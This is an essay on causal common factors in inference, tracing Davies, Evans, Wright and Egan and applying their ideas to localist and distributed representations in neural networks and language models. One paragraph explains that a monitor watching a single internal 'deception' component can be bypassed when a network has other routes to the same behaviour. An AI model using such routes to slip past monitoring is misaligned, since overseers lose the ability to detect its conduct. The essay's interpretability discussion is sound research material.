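# Causal common factors in inference: localist and distributed representations, and the search for reusable concepts in neural networks

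## Networks, inferences and two ways to store a concept

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple numerical elements. They acquire their abilities by training on examples, without a programmer writing down the rules. A trained network's answers often still fit a general rule. For example, it may output that each bachelor it encounters is unmarried. This regularity could come from one internal component that causes all of these answers, or from a separate cause for each. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies used the term "causal common factor" for a single component that mediates all the transitions sharing a pattern. Looking for such components is now part of interpretability research, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs.

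Suppose two small systems both answer "unmarried" for each of the same hundred bachelors. In the shared system, each man's name activates the same bachelor component, which has one connection to "unmarried". The list-like system has no bachelor component, and instead has a hundred separate connections, one from each name directly to "unmarried". Cutting the connection from the bachelor component makes all hundred answers fail, whereas cutting the connection from Adam's name in the list-like system makes only his answer fail.

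These two systems give the same answers to the usual questions, so those answers cannot tell them apart. The same problem arises with large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations. Unusual questions help somewhat, because a system that has memorised particular wordings will probably fail on a new one. But a correct answer to a new wording is only weak evidence against memorisation, because a longer list of memorised wordings could include it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to language models and gives the example of a classifier that sorts cats from dogs. It might follow a rule about ears or a rule about pupils, and a picture of a dog with floppy ears and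 slitted pupils could show which. That result would still describe only the classifier's behaviour. To find out which internal structure produces the behaviour, a researcher needs an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state or weight to see which outputs change.

Two networks can produce the same output but work very differently inside, which is easiest to see when both the output and the internal representations are pictures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull by computing the colour of each pixel from its position. One came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other to copy that image, which it did without visible error. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in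 the early layers and persists, so the two halves of the face depend largely on the same weights, and changing a single weight can open or close the whole mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry emerges only at the final output, the internal elements look like a patchwork, and changing a single weight smears the skull.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained copy has shared parts spread over many elements, which inspecting the elements one at a time would miss. They redescribed the network's activity along different axes and shifted many weights at once in random directions, and the disorder remained. The evidence comes from small networks that each draw one image, and they expressly do not conclude that every network trained in the ordinary way must turn out like this.

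### Units, weights and layers

A unit is one artificial neuron. It holds a single number, its activation, which it computes from the activations of other units. Each connection has a weight, and the unit multiplies each incoming activation by its connection's weight and adds up the products. With incoming activations of 1.0 and 0.5, and weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Most networks then apply another function to the sum. A common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

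Units are arranged in layers. Input units take their values from the data, output units give the result, and hidden units lie in between. The list of numbers that a layer's units take for a given input is called the layer's activation vector. For example, a layer of four units might have the vector (0.5, 0, 1.2, 0.1) for one sentence and a very different vector for the next. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. A researcher can therefore intervene by altering an activation during a single run, or by altering a weight, which affects every later run.

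In the standard training procedure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes, the weights start at random values, the network processes an example, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight slightly so that the output moves closer to the desired one. Repeating these small adjustments to reduce the error is called gradient descent. The plain procedure scores only outputs, so a list and a shared mechanism that produce the same outputs get the same score. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) starts from this point and adds a second term to the training score, which favours internal representations that a small auxiliary network can compress. The reasoning is that a regularity encoded once compresses better than one encoded in many unrelated pieces.

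Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector begins the token's residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each block of the model contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The heads move information between tokens, so that in "The Eiffel Tower is in" they can bring information about the tower to the last word, where the model must produce "Paris". The MLP passes each token's vector separately through a wide layer of hidden units. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after a block equals the stream before it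 plus the outputs of the heads and the MLP. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. Many recent models vary the design, for instance by dividing the MLP into several "experts", but keep the additive stream.

Two properties of the stream affect any search for a shared component. First, it has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, and a model may have dozens of such layers. Second, the stream's individual coordinates have no special role, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. By contrast, each hidden unit of an MLP is a natural place to look for a shared component, because a function such as ReLU acts on each unit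 separately.

### What counts as an inference

An inference, as used here, is a network's transition from a state that represents one thing to a state or output that represents something that follows from it. Going from "Adam is a bachelor" to "Adam is unmarried" is an inference. So is going from a question about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", although that conclusion follows from a fact of geography rather than the meaning of a word. Going from "salt" to "pepper" is not an inference, because nothing about pepper follows from salt, however often the two words occur together.

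This definition requires the states at both ends to stand for something. Davies requires this too, and Budding thinks language models easily meet the requirement because their inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention. Neither Davies nor Budding requires the states in the middle to stand for something as well. The definition also does not require a network to reason as a person does, with awareness or with reasons it could defend. The hundred-line list of bachelors therefore makes inferences in this minimal sense, and we can ask how many causes lie behind them, as we can for any network.

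### Localist and distributed representation

Barez and colleagues use "concept" to mean a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. A concept need not have a name in any human language. Networks can store concepts in two broad ways.

In a localist representation, one unit or a small dedicated group of units stands for one concept. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines the simplest version as one computing element for each entity, and notes that it is easy to understand because the structure of the hardware mirrors the structure of the knowledge. The proverbial example is the "grandmother neuron", a single cell that fires when a person thinks of their grandmother.

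In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto call this a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons. An early example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it developed one characteristic pattern of activity across all its hidden units for vowels and another for consonants, rather than a separate unit for each.

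Three units and three unrelated concepts are enough to show the contrast:

| Concept | Localist code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| bachelor | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| violin | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| harbour | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

An active first unit means "bachelor" in the localist code, but in the distributed code it could mean "bachelor" or "harbour", depending on the other units. A later unit can detect "bachelor" by adding the first two activations and subtracting the third, which gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for "bachelor", 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for "violin" and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for "harbour". In this small case, a distributed concept can therefore still drive one dedicated connection to "unmarried". This is harder in large networks, because they may hold more concepts than they have units (superposition) and the pattern for a concept may change with its context.

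How a network stores a concept is a separate question from how many causes its inferences have. A network could store the list of a hundred bachelors in a fully local code, with one unit for each man, and still have no cause common to all its answers.

### What hangs on the answer

Suppose a developer finds that a model draws a wrong conclusion in one kind of case and trains it further on examples of that kind. The correction can carry over to related cases if one component serves them all. If each case has its own cause, the others stay wrong or are accidentally made worse by the new training. Kumar and colleagues imagine a network with separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, where learning a better method for calculus would not improve the arithmetic in physics. However, a mistaken change to a shared component will spread just as widely as a correction.

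Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a version of this on the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V with two mirror-image arms. They built some networks by hand, in which two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and the next layer adds them. After that layer, 3 and −3 produce the same number, so a single later weight can set the slope of both arms. They trained other networks of the same size, four layers of twenty units, to fit the same curve by gradient descent. They then trained both kinds further, using only inputs of zero or more, to lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 and bring it back to 1. After twenty such rounds, the hand-built networks had preserved the left arm far better, as measured by the error on negative inputs.

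The benefit depended on small steps, with about five stages between the two slopes. When Lehman and Stanley switched to the new slope all at once, training partly broke the shared structure. The benefit also vanished when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not fit the network's built-in symmetry. In a second set of experiments, on Picbreeder images, adding spare units to a well-organised network made it forget more, apparently because training built new pathways from the spare units that ignored the old organisation. Lehman and Stanley built the V-shaped networks with a shared cause by hand, so the result bears on the value of sharing once a network has it, but not on how often ordinary training produces it.

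The same issue is more serious in safety monitoring. A monitor might watch one internal component that stands for, say, deception, and raise an alarm when it becomes active. This works if every use of the concept passes through that component. If the network has several routes to the same behaviour, it can use another one without triggering the alarm. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, in which a language model declines a request. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream, a fixed pattern of relative activation over its coordinates, that can push a model towards refusing or away from it. The survey points out that other structures, which nobody has found yet, may also matter for refusal. An intervention that changes behaviour establishes that a component is a cause, but it takes a much wider search to show that the component is the cause in every case.

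Knowing that one mechanism handles all cases of a kind also gives a developer some reason to expect that it will handle the next one. Budding recalls an image classifier that labelled horses correctly in testing, but only by detecting a watermark that happened to be on all the horse pictures in the data. It would have failed on a horse picture without the watermark. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered 9 in all three trials. Asked for the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three trials. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model used different procedures for different objects. That is a natural reading, but the answers alone cannot establish it, since a single adding mechanism that received the wrong count of geese would make the same mistake.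 They also note that such mistakes become rarer as models grow, though this need not mean that larger models use a single procedure.

According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), deep networks often do not learn a small set of rules that they reuse everywhere, but some do learn simple internal structures that apply across their whole domain. A developer who wants to rely on a shared cause therefore has to look for it in each network and for each family of inferences.

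## What makes a component a causal common factor

Davies's definition of a causal common factor grew out of a dispute about human grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky had proposed that speakers tacitly know the grammatical rules of their language, and that these rules guide their speech even though most speakers could not state them. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), which starts from a distinction between fitting and guiding. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly, but a rule guides behaviour only if it is one of the causes. Quine thought this happens only when the speaker knows the rule and can state it, as someone learning English from a textbook often can.

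Chomsky's tacit rules fall somewhere in between, but different sets of rules can fit the same speech. For a sentence with parts A, B and C, one grammar might join A to B first while another joins B to C first, and both could allow exactly the same sentences. Quine's challenge was to explain what makes one of them the grammar a speaker follows, when both fit the speech and the speaker can report neither. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King describes a general consensus that Chomsky answered the challenge, and argues that the consensus is wrong. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the answer that led to causal common factors by asking what would have to differ inside the speaker.

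### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans's *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) describes a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One theory of what they mean has a separate axiom for each sentence, such as the axiom that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. A second theory has an axiom for each word ("a" stands for John, "F" applies to whatever is bald) and derives the meaning of "Fa" from the axioms for "a" and "F". Both theories fit a speaker who understands all 100 sentences.

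Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains how Evans chose between the two theories. The first describes a speaker with a hundred separate internal states. The second describes a speaker with twenty. Any sentence engages two of these, and each helps to cause the speaker's response to ten sentences. Evans called the states dispositions, meaning the underlying states that produce the speaker's responses and not just the tendency to respond in certain ways. How a speaker gains and loses understanding is evidence of which theory fits. Someone who has heard "Fa" and "Gb" and at once understands "Ga" probably has a state for each word. So does someone who, after an injury, no longer understands any of the ten sentences containing "a" but still understands the others.

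Evans did not think of these states as beliefs. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can act on that belief in many ways, depending on what else she wants. She may keep the food away from her family, or take small doses to build up resistance. A rat that has learned to avoid the food can use what it learned only to avoid it. A speaker's grasp of "a" is closer to the rat's state, because it serves only to understand sentences that contain "a". This makes the idea easier to apply to networks, since we don't first have to decide whether a network believes anything.

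Davies turned the proposal into a general requirement. If the theory is to describe the speaker, then wherever two derivations share an axiom, the speaker's two responses must share a cause. For example, the meaning of "Fa" is derived from the axioms for "F" and "a", and the meaning of "Ga" from the axioms for "G" and "a", so the speaker's responses to the two sentences must have a common cause corresponding to the axiom for "a". Quine's two grammars could then fit the same speech and still differ in a testable way, because they predict different patterns in which sentences would change together if something inside the speaker changed.

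Wright doubted Evans's version because, if the aim is to describe causes, one could keep the hundred axioms and add a note that a single state takes part in the responses to all ten sentences containing "a". The note would give the causal information, and the axioms for words would add nothing to it. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, because Evans wanted a reason to prefer the theory with axioms for words. It matters little for a study of networks, where researchers are trying to establish the causal fact that the note would record.

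Another of Wright's objections is more relevant to networks. The word-by-word theory needs twenty-one axioms, but Evans counted only twenty states. The extra axiom is the rule for combining a name and a predicate, by which the sentence is true if the predicate applies to whatever the name stands for. On Evans's definitions, grasping a name already includes being ready to combine it with any predicate one knows, so a twenty-first state would have no role. A rule can therefore be indispensable to the description of a system without having a component of its own. A differently built speaker might have a separate combining mechanism, and damage to it would leave the speaker able to understand every word but no sentences.

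Wright preferred to think of the theory as a computer program that the speaker embodies, as a homing pigeon might embody a program for finding its way. This view gives no reason to expect exactly one physical state for each axiom. Wright admitted that it was unclear what it means to embody information. Any account must distinguish a system that holds one item and uses it ten times from a system that holds ten items, and Davies designed his requirement to draw that distinction.

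### Syst and List

Davies also illustrated the contrast with two imaginary readers, Syst and List, who pronounce the same 125 three-letter strings correctly. Each position in a string has five possible letters, so fifteen letter–sound rules cover all the strings, one for each letter in each position. Each rule applies to 25 strings. Syst has a component for each rule and uses three of them to read any string, whereas List has a separate entry for each whole string. If both readers are working normally and see only these strings, nobody can tell them apart by listening.

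Syst and List fail differently when damaged. If Syst loses the rule for an initial b, it gets the 25 strings that begin with b wrong, and the other 100 are unaffected. If it also loses the rule for a final t, the total rises to 45, because five strings begin with b and end with t. List gets one string wrong for each damaged entry, so the same 25 errors would occur only if the entries for all the strings beginning with b were damaged and no others were. There are about 1.3 × 10²⁶ ways to pick 25 strings out of 125, and only fifteen of them match a rule, so independent failures would practically never produce such a pattern.

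But failures can be correlated. If List stores its entries in alphabetical order, the strings beginning with b are next to each other, and damage to one stretch of memory could remove all of them. The strings ending in t, however, are spread through the list at every fifth entry, so an investigator who suspects a list should look at losses for letters in more than one position.

We can also tell the readers apart by revising how they pronounce a letter. Suppose an initial c must now sound like s instead of k. Syst needs one change to pronounce all 25 strings the new way, including strings it was never corrected on. List needs 25 changes, and halfway through them it will pronounce some strings the old way and others the new way.

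The readers also differ in how they extend to new cases. Five well-chosen strings contain all fifteen letters, so if Syst already treats each letter as contributing one sound, in order, it can learn its rules from those five strings and then read the other 120. List has to be trained on all 125. Similarly, ten sentences in Evans's language can contain all twenty words, and the speaker can work out the other ninety. Adding a sixth possible first letter requires one new rule in Syst and 25 new entries in List.

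Extension is weaker evidence than loss or revision about how a system works now. List might come with a separate program that uses the rules to write new entries whenever someone adds a letter. List would then read new strings correctly, although each reading would still have its own cause. The entries would have a common origin, but the rules would play no part in the reading. Something similar could be true of a network whose training had filled in a very large list.

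Many systems will also fall between the two. A third reader, not in Davies's example, could have rules for the five first letters and stored sounds for the 25 possible two-letter endings.

| | Syst | Rules for first letters, stored endings | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items stored | 15 | 30 | 125 |
| Strings lost when one item fails | 25 | 25 for a first letter, 5 for an ending | 1 |
| Items to change when a middle letter gets a new sound | 1 | 5 | 25 |
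| Fewest strings that contain every item | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The third reader has a common cause for each first letter but none for a middle letter. For this reason, Davies defined causal systematicity relative to a pattern. We can ask whether a network is systematic with respect to initial b, or to the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried", but not whether it is systematic as a whole. Budding adds that the patterns of interest in a language model are semantic. For example, many sentences mention the Eiffel Tower in different words, and the question is whether one process leads from all of them to "Paris".

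### The shared mechanism has to do the work

Davies gave the strictest version of the requirement in a 1991 chapter, *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*. Egan (1995) quotes its main passages in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Let G be a generalisation that describes a pattern in a system's behaviour, for example that every string beginning with b is pronounced with an initial b sound. The system is causally systematic relative to G if it contains a mechanism whose presence explains all the transitions that conform to G. Davies writes that "the common mechanism should actually mediate between inputs and outputs in accordance with G", so it is not enough for the mechanism to be involved somewhere along the way.

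This excludes, for example, a single loudspeaker that plays all of List's pronunciations. Unplugging it silences all 125 strings, but it plays whatever it receives and does nothing to connect b with its sound. A harder case is a version of List that keeps its 25 entries for b on one memory chip with its own power supply. Cutting the power silences exactly the strings that Syst loses when it loses its b rule. But adjusting the power supply couldn't make those strings begin with a p sound. That would take 25 new entries, whereas in Syst it takes one change to one component. Deleting a component and seeing the right answers disappear is therefore weaker evidence that it is a causal common factor than altering it and seeing all of the answers change in the same, predictable way.

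The hundred bachelors from the previous section raise the same problem. In the list-like system, a hundred separate connections all end at the output "unmarried". Deleting that output would make all hundred answers fail, so in that sense the answers share a cause. But the output comes after the step that needs explaining, since each name has its own link to the conclusion. In the shared system, the paths meet before that step.

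The whole network cannot serve as the common mechanism either. A transformer applies the same weights to every sentence, so all its weights take part in every inference, whether it has learned a rule or a list. To make a useful claim, one has to identify a smaller part of the network and show that this part carries out the step described by G.

Budding also requires that a common factor take part in transitions of the given type and in no others. If one component causes a model's answers about the capital of France, changing it should alter all of those answers and leave answers about other countries' capitals unchanged. The passages that Egan quotes do not include this requirement, and at first sight it looks too strong. A bachelor component that could lead only to "unmarried" would be inadequate as a concept, because "adult" and "man" also follow from "bachelor".

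### Shared states and shared processors

Whether Budding's demand is reasonable depends on whether the component is a state or a processor. A state is a temporary condition of the system that may represent something, such as an active unit or a pattern of activity over many units. A processor turns states into other states. In the shared bachelor system, the active bachelor component is a state, and the connection from it to "unmarried" is a processor. The state can lead to several conclusions through several connections, so it would be a mistake to require that it serve only one. The requirement is sensible for the connection to "unmarried" because that connection makes just one kind of step.

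Inferences can share a state without sharing the processor that acts on it. Suppose the names of a hundred bachelors all activate the same bachelor component, but each man has a separate gate leading to the conclusion "unmarried", which opens only when the bachelor component and his name are both active. Disabling the bachelor component would stop all hundred conclusions, while disabling Adam's gate would stop only the conclusion about Adam. A researcher looking for a shared representation of bachelors would find one, even though the system had learned the step to "unmarried" separately for each man. A new bachelor's name would activate the bachelor component, but the system would not conclude that he is unmarried because it has no gate for him.

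A processor can be a common factor even when the states it operates on are not. The adding circuit in a pocket calculator handles both 2 + 3 and 40 + 7, which have no number in common, and it meets the strict condition because its wiring carries out addition. List might also use one processor for all its strings, a search procedure that compares the input with each entry until it finds a match and then reads out the sound. Like the loudspeaker, this procedure fails the strict condition because it would read out a wrong entry as readily as a right one.

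Davies's wording covers both processors and states. In the 1990 passage that Budding quotes, Davies asks for "a component mechanism or processor". In the 1991 discussion of concepts, the common explanation of two inferences refers to "a common state". Someone examining a neural network has to distinguish the two, since activations are states and weights belong to the processors. A single pattern of activation for "bachelor" would establish a shared state, but it would leave open whether the network has one mechanism for the next step or a hundred separate ones.

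### Does having a concept require a shared cause?

Davies used the condition in an argument about what it is to be a thinker. Someone who knows that Oscar is a bachelor and that Elmer is a bachelor appreciates that both are unmarried. Davies held that the two inferences share more than a form because both show a single capacity, mastery of the concept of being a bachelor. Davies thought a single capacity called for a single explanation, which meant a state common to both inferences. If so, anyone who has the concept must be causally systematic with respect to the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Davies called this view of thought neo-Fregean, after the logician Gottlob Frege, and regarded it as part of the everyday idea of a thinker.

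Davies also held that networks with distributed representations typically fail the condition. His argument therefore implied that if the human mind turned out to be such a network, people would not be thinkers in the everyday sense. The chapter's abstract cautiously calls this a prima facie tension between common sense and network models of the mind. Davies thought the conclusion could be ruled out in advance only by judging thinkers on behaviour alone, with no conditions on what goes on inside them. He rejected that as a form of behaviourism, and Egan presumes that, if forced to choose, Davies would give up the claim that people have beliefs rather than accept behaviourism.

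Egan accepts that a thinker's inferences about bachelors show mastery of one concept, but she denies that everyday psychology includes any view about how such mastery works. People explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires, which they treat as internal causes, but they leave open what those causes consist of. Egan cites research showing that children can competently explain behaviour this way by about age six, though there is no evidence that they have formed opinions about the architecture of the mind. She finds no shared opinion among adults either. She thinks the demand for one common state behind these inferences comes from the theory that the mind is a computer operating on symbols, which philosophers had absorbed so thoroughly that they mistook part of it for common sense.

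This does not make Egan a behaviourist. She describes a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists control it remotely. The robot may have no beliefs, since the causes of its behaviour lie outside it. So everyday psychology places some condition on what happens inside a thinker, but a much weaker one than Davies's.

The evidence about children is less decisive than Egan suggests, because a concept can have implications that its users have never considered. A better test would be what people say once they learn how a particular system works. Suppose a machine has drawn a hundred correct conclusions about bachelors through a hundred separate links. On Egan's account, it could have mastered the concept, since its conclusions come from its own internal states and she expressly allows that a concept might be no more than a set of dispositions to draw certain inferences.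 Many people would probably hesitate to agree, especially after seeing the machine fail on the next bachelor. Their hesitation gives Davies some support, but it may come entirely from the failure, which is a fact about behaviour. A machine with enough links to cover every bachelor anyone will ever mention would not fail. Ordinary usage doesn't seem to settle whether that machine has the concept, so Egan seems to be right that Davies needed more than common sense to reach the conclusion.

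Egan's restatement of Davies's view is also stronger than the passages she quotes. Under what she calls the uniform realization constraint, a system has a concept only if it has one type of state that realises the concept and takes part in every process involving it. Davies's definition of causal systematicity concerns one pattern at a time. A network that used one state whenever it went from "bachelor" to "unmarried" and a different one whenever it went from "bachelor" to "adult" would be causally systematic for each pattern but would violate Egan's constraint. Reusable concepts are closer to what Egan's version requires, so finding a common cause for one family of inferences does not establish that a network has them.

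### The condition applied to networks

Davies and Egan disagree mostly about who counts as a thinker. Someone inspecting a network can set that question aside without weakening the condition. Whether one mechanism takes the network from "bachelor" to "unmarried" in every case is a factual question. Egan does not dispute this, since she leaves the mechanisms behind concept mastery to cognitive scientists.

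Her reply means that a model can have a concept without having a shared cause, so a researcher who finds a hundred separate causes has not shown that the model lacks the concept. Budding similarly applies Davies's conditions to language models without addressing whether a system that meets them has knowledge in any fuller sense.

Moving to networks does not settle what counts as one component. Wright complained that Evans had given no clear account of when two brain states are the same state. Egan, answering a related argument by the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, suggests that the answer can depend on the level of description. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with one distinct effect, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The general point is sound, although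 the example is odd, because biochemists have known since the 1950s which change in haemoglobin causes the disease. Fifty units that each have other functions could together form a single cause of the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried" if one change to their joint pattern altered every such conclusion in the same way. A researcher who looked for causes unit by unit would find only mixed functions and could easily conclude that the network had no common factor.

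## One unit for one concept

A shared cause is easiest to find when a single unit stands for the concept. For example, a small network can draw two of the inferences Davies discussed, from "Oscar is a bachelor" to "Oscar is unmarried" and from "Elmer is a bachelor" to "Elmer is unmarried". Every unit is either on (1) or off (0). The hidden layer has a unit for Oscar, a unit for Elmer, and a unit B for being a bachelor. Each premise switches on B and the unit for the man it mentions. Each conclusion has its own output unit, which adds the activations of B and that man's unit and switches on if the sum exceeds 1.5.

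Given the premise about Oscar, the sum for "Oscar is unmarried" is 1 + 1 = 2, so that output fires. The sum for "Elmer is unmarried" is 1 + 0 = 1, so that output doesn't fire. A premise such as "Oscar is tall" would switch on Oscar's unit without B, so the sum for "Oscar is unmarried" would be only 1. If we delete B, no sum can exceed 1, and the network can't reach either conclusion.

B is a shared state, but it has a separate connection to each output, so the network has no shared processor for the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Adding a hidden unit U, for "unmarried", would supply one. B would switch on U, and each output would add the man's unit to U instead of to B. Every step from "bachelor" to "unmarried" would then use the single connection from B to U.

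A second network gives the same two answers with one hidden unit for each premise. One unit turns on for "Oscar is a bachelor" and activates "Oscar is unmarried", and the other does the same for Elmer. Deleting either unit removes one conclusion and leaves the other intact. This network is also localist, since each hidden unit stands for exactly one thing, but the two inferences have no hidden unit in common. A localist code makes a common factor easy to find if there is one, because we can see what each unit stands for and delete it, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

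The psychologists Plaut and McClelland (2010) point out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that a code is localist only relative to a set of entities. Their example is a well-known model of reading with one layer of units for letters in each position and another for whole words. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. Similarly, the first bachelor network is localist for concepts and distributed for premises. "Oscar is a bachelor" is a pattern over two units, and it overlaps with "Elmer is a bachelor" at B. This overlap gives the two inferences a common cause. The second network is localist for whole premises, so the patterns for different premises don't overlap.

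### The case for dedicated units

By the late 1990s, most psychologists who built neural network models used fully distributed ones. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto*, Page (2000) argued that they had underestimated localist models. He called a model localist if it contains localist representations of the things it is meant to explain, even if it also contains distributed ones. Page (2017) restates the definition in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*. A model of word recognition is localist if, for every familiar word, at least one unit responds more strongly to that word than to anything else.

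This definition lets a unit respond to other things too, as long as it responds less strongly. Page imagines a cell for his great-aunt, who looked like his grandmother. A picture of the grandmother would activate the cell fairly strongly, while a picture of the wrestler Giant Haystacks would hardly activate it. The cell therefore carries information about which picture is present, although it stands for neither person.

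Page used this point against an influential 1996 study in which Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys. They could distinguish up to about ten faces from two or three cells, and about a hundred from eleven to thirteen cells, at the same accuracy. They estimated that N cells could represent about 3 × 2^(0.4N) faces, and concluded from this exponential growth that the code was "truly distributed". Page replied that a set of great-aunt cells would produce the same growth, because each cell's partial responses add some independent information. He then simulated a localist network for recognising faces and reproduced the pattern. If he is right, we cannot tell from recordings of activity, however good, which kind of code a system uses.

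Jeffrey Bowers, another psychologist, defended the idea of grandmother cells. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he stresses that the theory is about how the brain codes familiar items, and that nobody ever proposed single neurons for unfamiliar words or novel faces. He also distinguishes what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. Plaut and McClelland, who reject his theory, think this distinction makes sense if it concerns knowledge stored in connections. In the reading model, only the unit for "time" has connections recording that those four letters make a word. If we remove that unit, the model no longer recognizes "time" as a word, although its letters still activate the letter layer. On this reading, Bowers is making a claim about causes, which we can test directly by deleting a unit.

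In *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000), a commentary on Page, the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin argue that a brain working with noisy signals can detect and count important events more efficiently if it represents them in a localist way. The three-unit distributed code from earlier, where "bachelor" is (1, 1, 0), "violin" is (0, 1, 1) and "harbour" is (1, 0, 1), shows the difficulty with counting. If we add "candle" as (1, 1, 1) and keep a running total for each unit, one bachelor, one violin and one harbour give the totals (2, 2, 2), and so do two candles. Four dedicated units would keep the counts separate. But the distributed code can represent the fourth concept without a fourth unit, and in *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations* (2001), Gardner-Medwin and Barlow accept that such codes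 are more versatile, because they can register many events that nobody foresaw.

Cook argues in *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), another reply to Page, that the greatest advantage of localist networks is that people can understand them, whereas distributed networks normally cannot be interpreted. The two bachelor networks support the claim about localist networks, since anyone who inspects them can see that one shares a cause and the other does not.

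### What dedicated units cost

A localist layer of 100 units can represent at most 100 concepts. If each concept is instead a pair of active units, the same layer has 4,950 possible patterns, though not all of them can be used at once because active pairs interfere with each other.

Dedicated units are also vulnerable to damage. Losing B removes all the information about bachelors in the first bachelor network, a kind of failure the psychologist Max Coltheart has called "graceless degradation". Rolls, Treves and Tovee list tolerance of damage among the main advantages of distributed codes. Page proposes keeping several copies of each unit, which his definition allows. Suppose we replace B with two copies, each with a weight of 0.7 to both outputs. With both copies and Oscar's unit active, the sum for "Oscar is unmarried" is 0.7 + 0.7 + 1 = 2.4. If one copy is lost, the sum is 1.7, which is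 still above 1.5. The two copies alone give only 1.4, so the premise about Oscar does not activate the conclusion about Elmer. But the network now uses two units for one concept, and a researcher who deletes units one at a time would conclude that neither copy matters.

New and varied cases are the hardest problem for a localist system. Plaut and McClelland ask how such a system would recognise the piece of toast that Bowers had for breakfast on a particular morning, which he had never seen before. A single unit for all toast would treat buttered and unbuttered slices alike, though the difference sometimes matters. Finer units would always miss some further distinction. The system could instead have a unit for every slice ever seen, and a new slice would activate many of these units, each to the extent that the new slice resembled the one it stood for. That would work, and it is close to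 what Page's great-aunt cell does with an unfamiliar face. But Plaut and McClelland object that the knowledge used to recognise toast would then be in the connections of many units, which is no longer a localist representation of toast.

Unit B has the same limitation. It gives the same signal for a twenty-year-old student and a retired priest, which is enough to conclude that both are unmarried but not to guess which of them is looking for a partner. In a distributed code, the patterns for the two men could overlap where the men are alike and differ elsewhere. But B should ignore these differences if its only purpose is to be the single cause of one family of inferences.

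Plaut and McClelland would rather discover a network's representations than stipulate them. They think the task and the learning procedure affect how many units become active and how similar the things that activate each unit are. Activity tends to be denser when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser when similar inputs may need quite different outputs, as in recognising words and faces.

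### Single units in trained networks

Some hidden units in networks trained by gradient descent appear to specialise in one concept, although nobody assigns concepts to them. In 2017, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, in a network trained on product reviews. Two years later, Lakretz and colleagues described units for grammatical number in an older type of language model. A model needs this information to choose "are" over "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun is singular. The team tested the units' causal role by ablation, which means disabling a unit, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average, and measuring what goes wrong.

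Finding a selective unit does not establish that the network relies on it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested this in networks that classify images. It measured a unit's selectivity as the difference between its average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. The researchers then ablated units and checked whether removing the more selective ones did more damage. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

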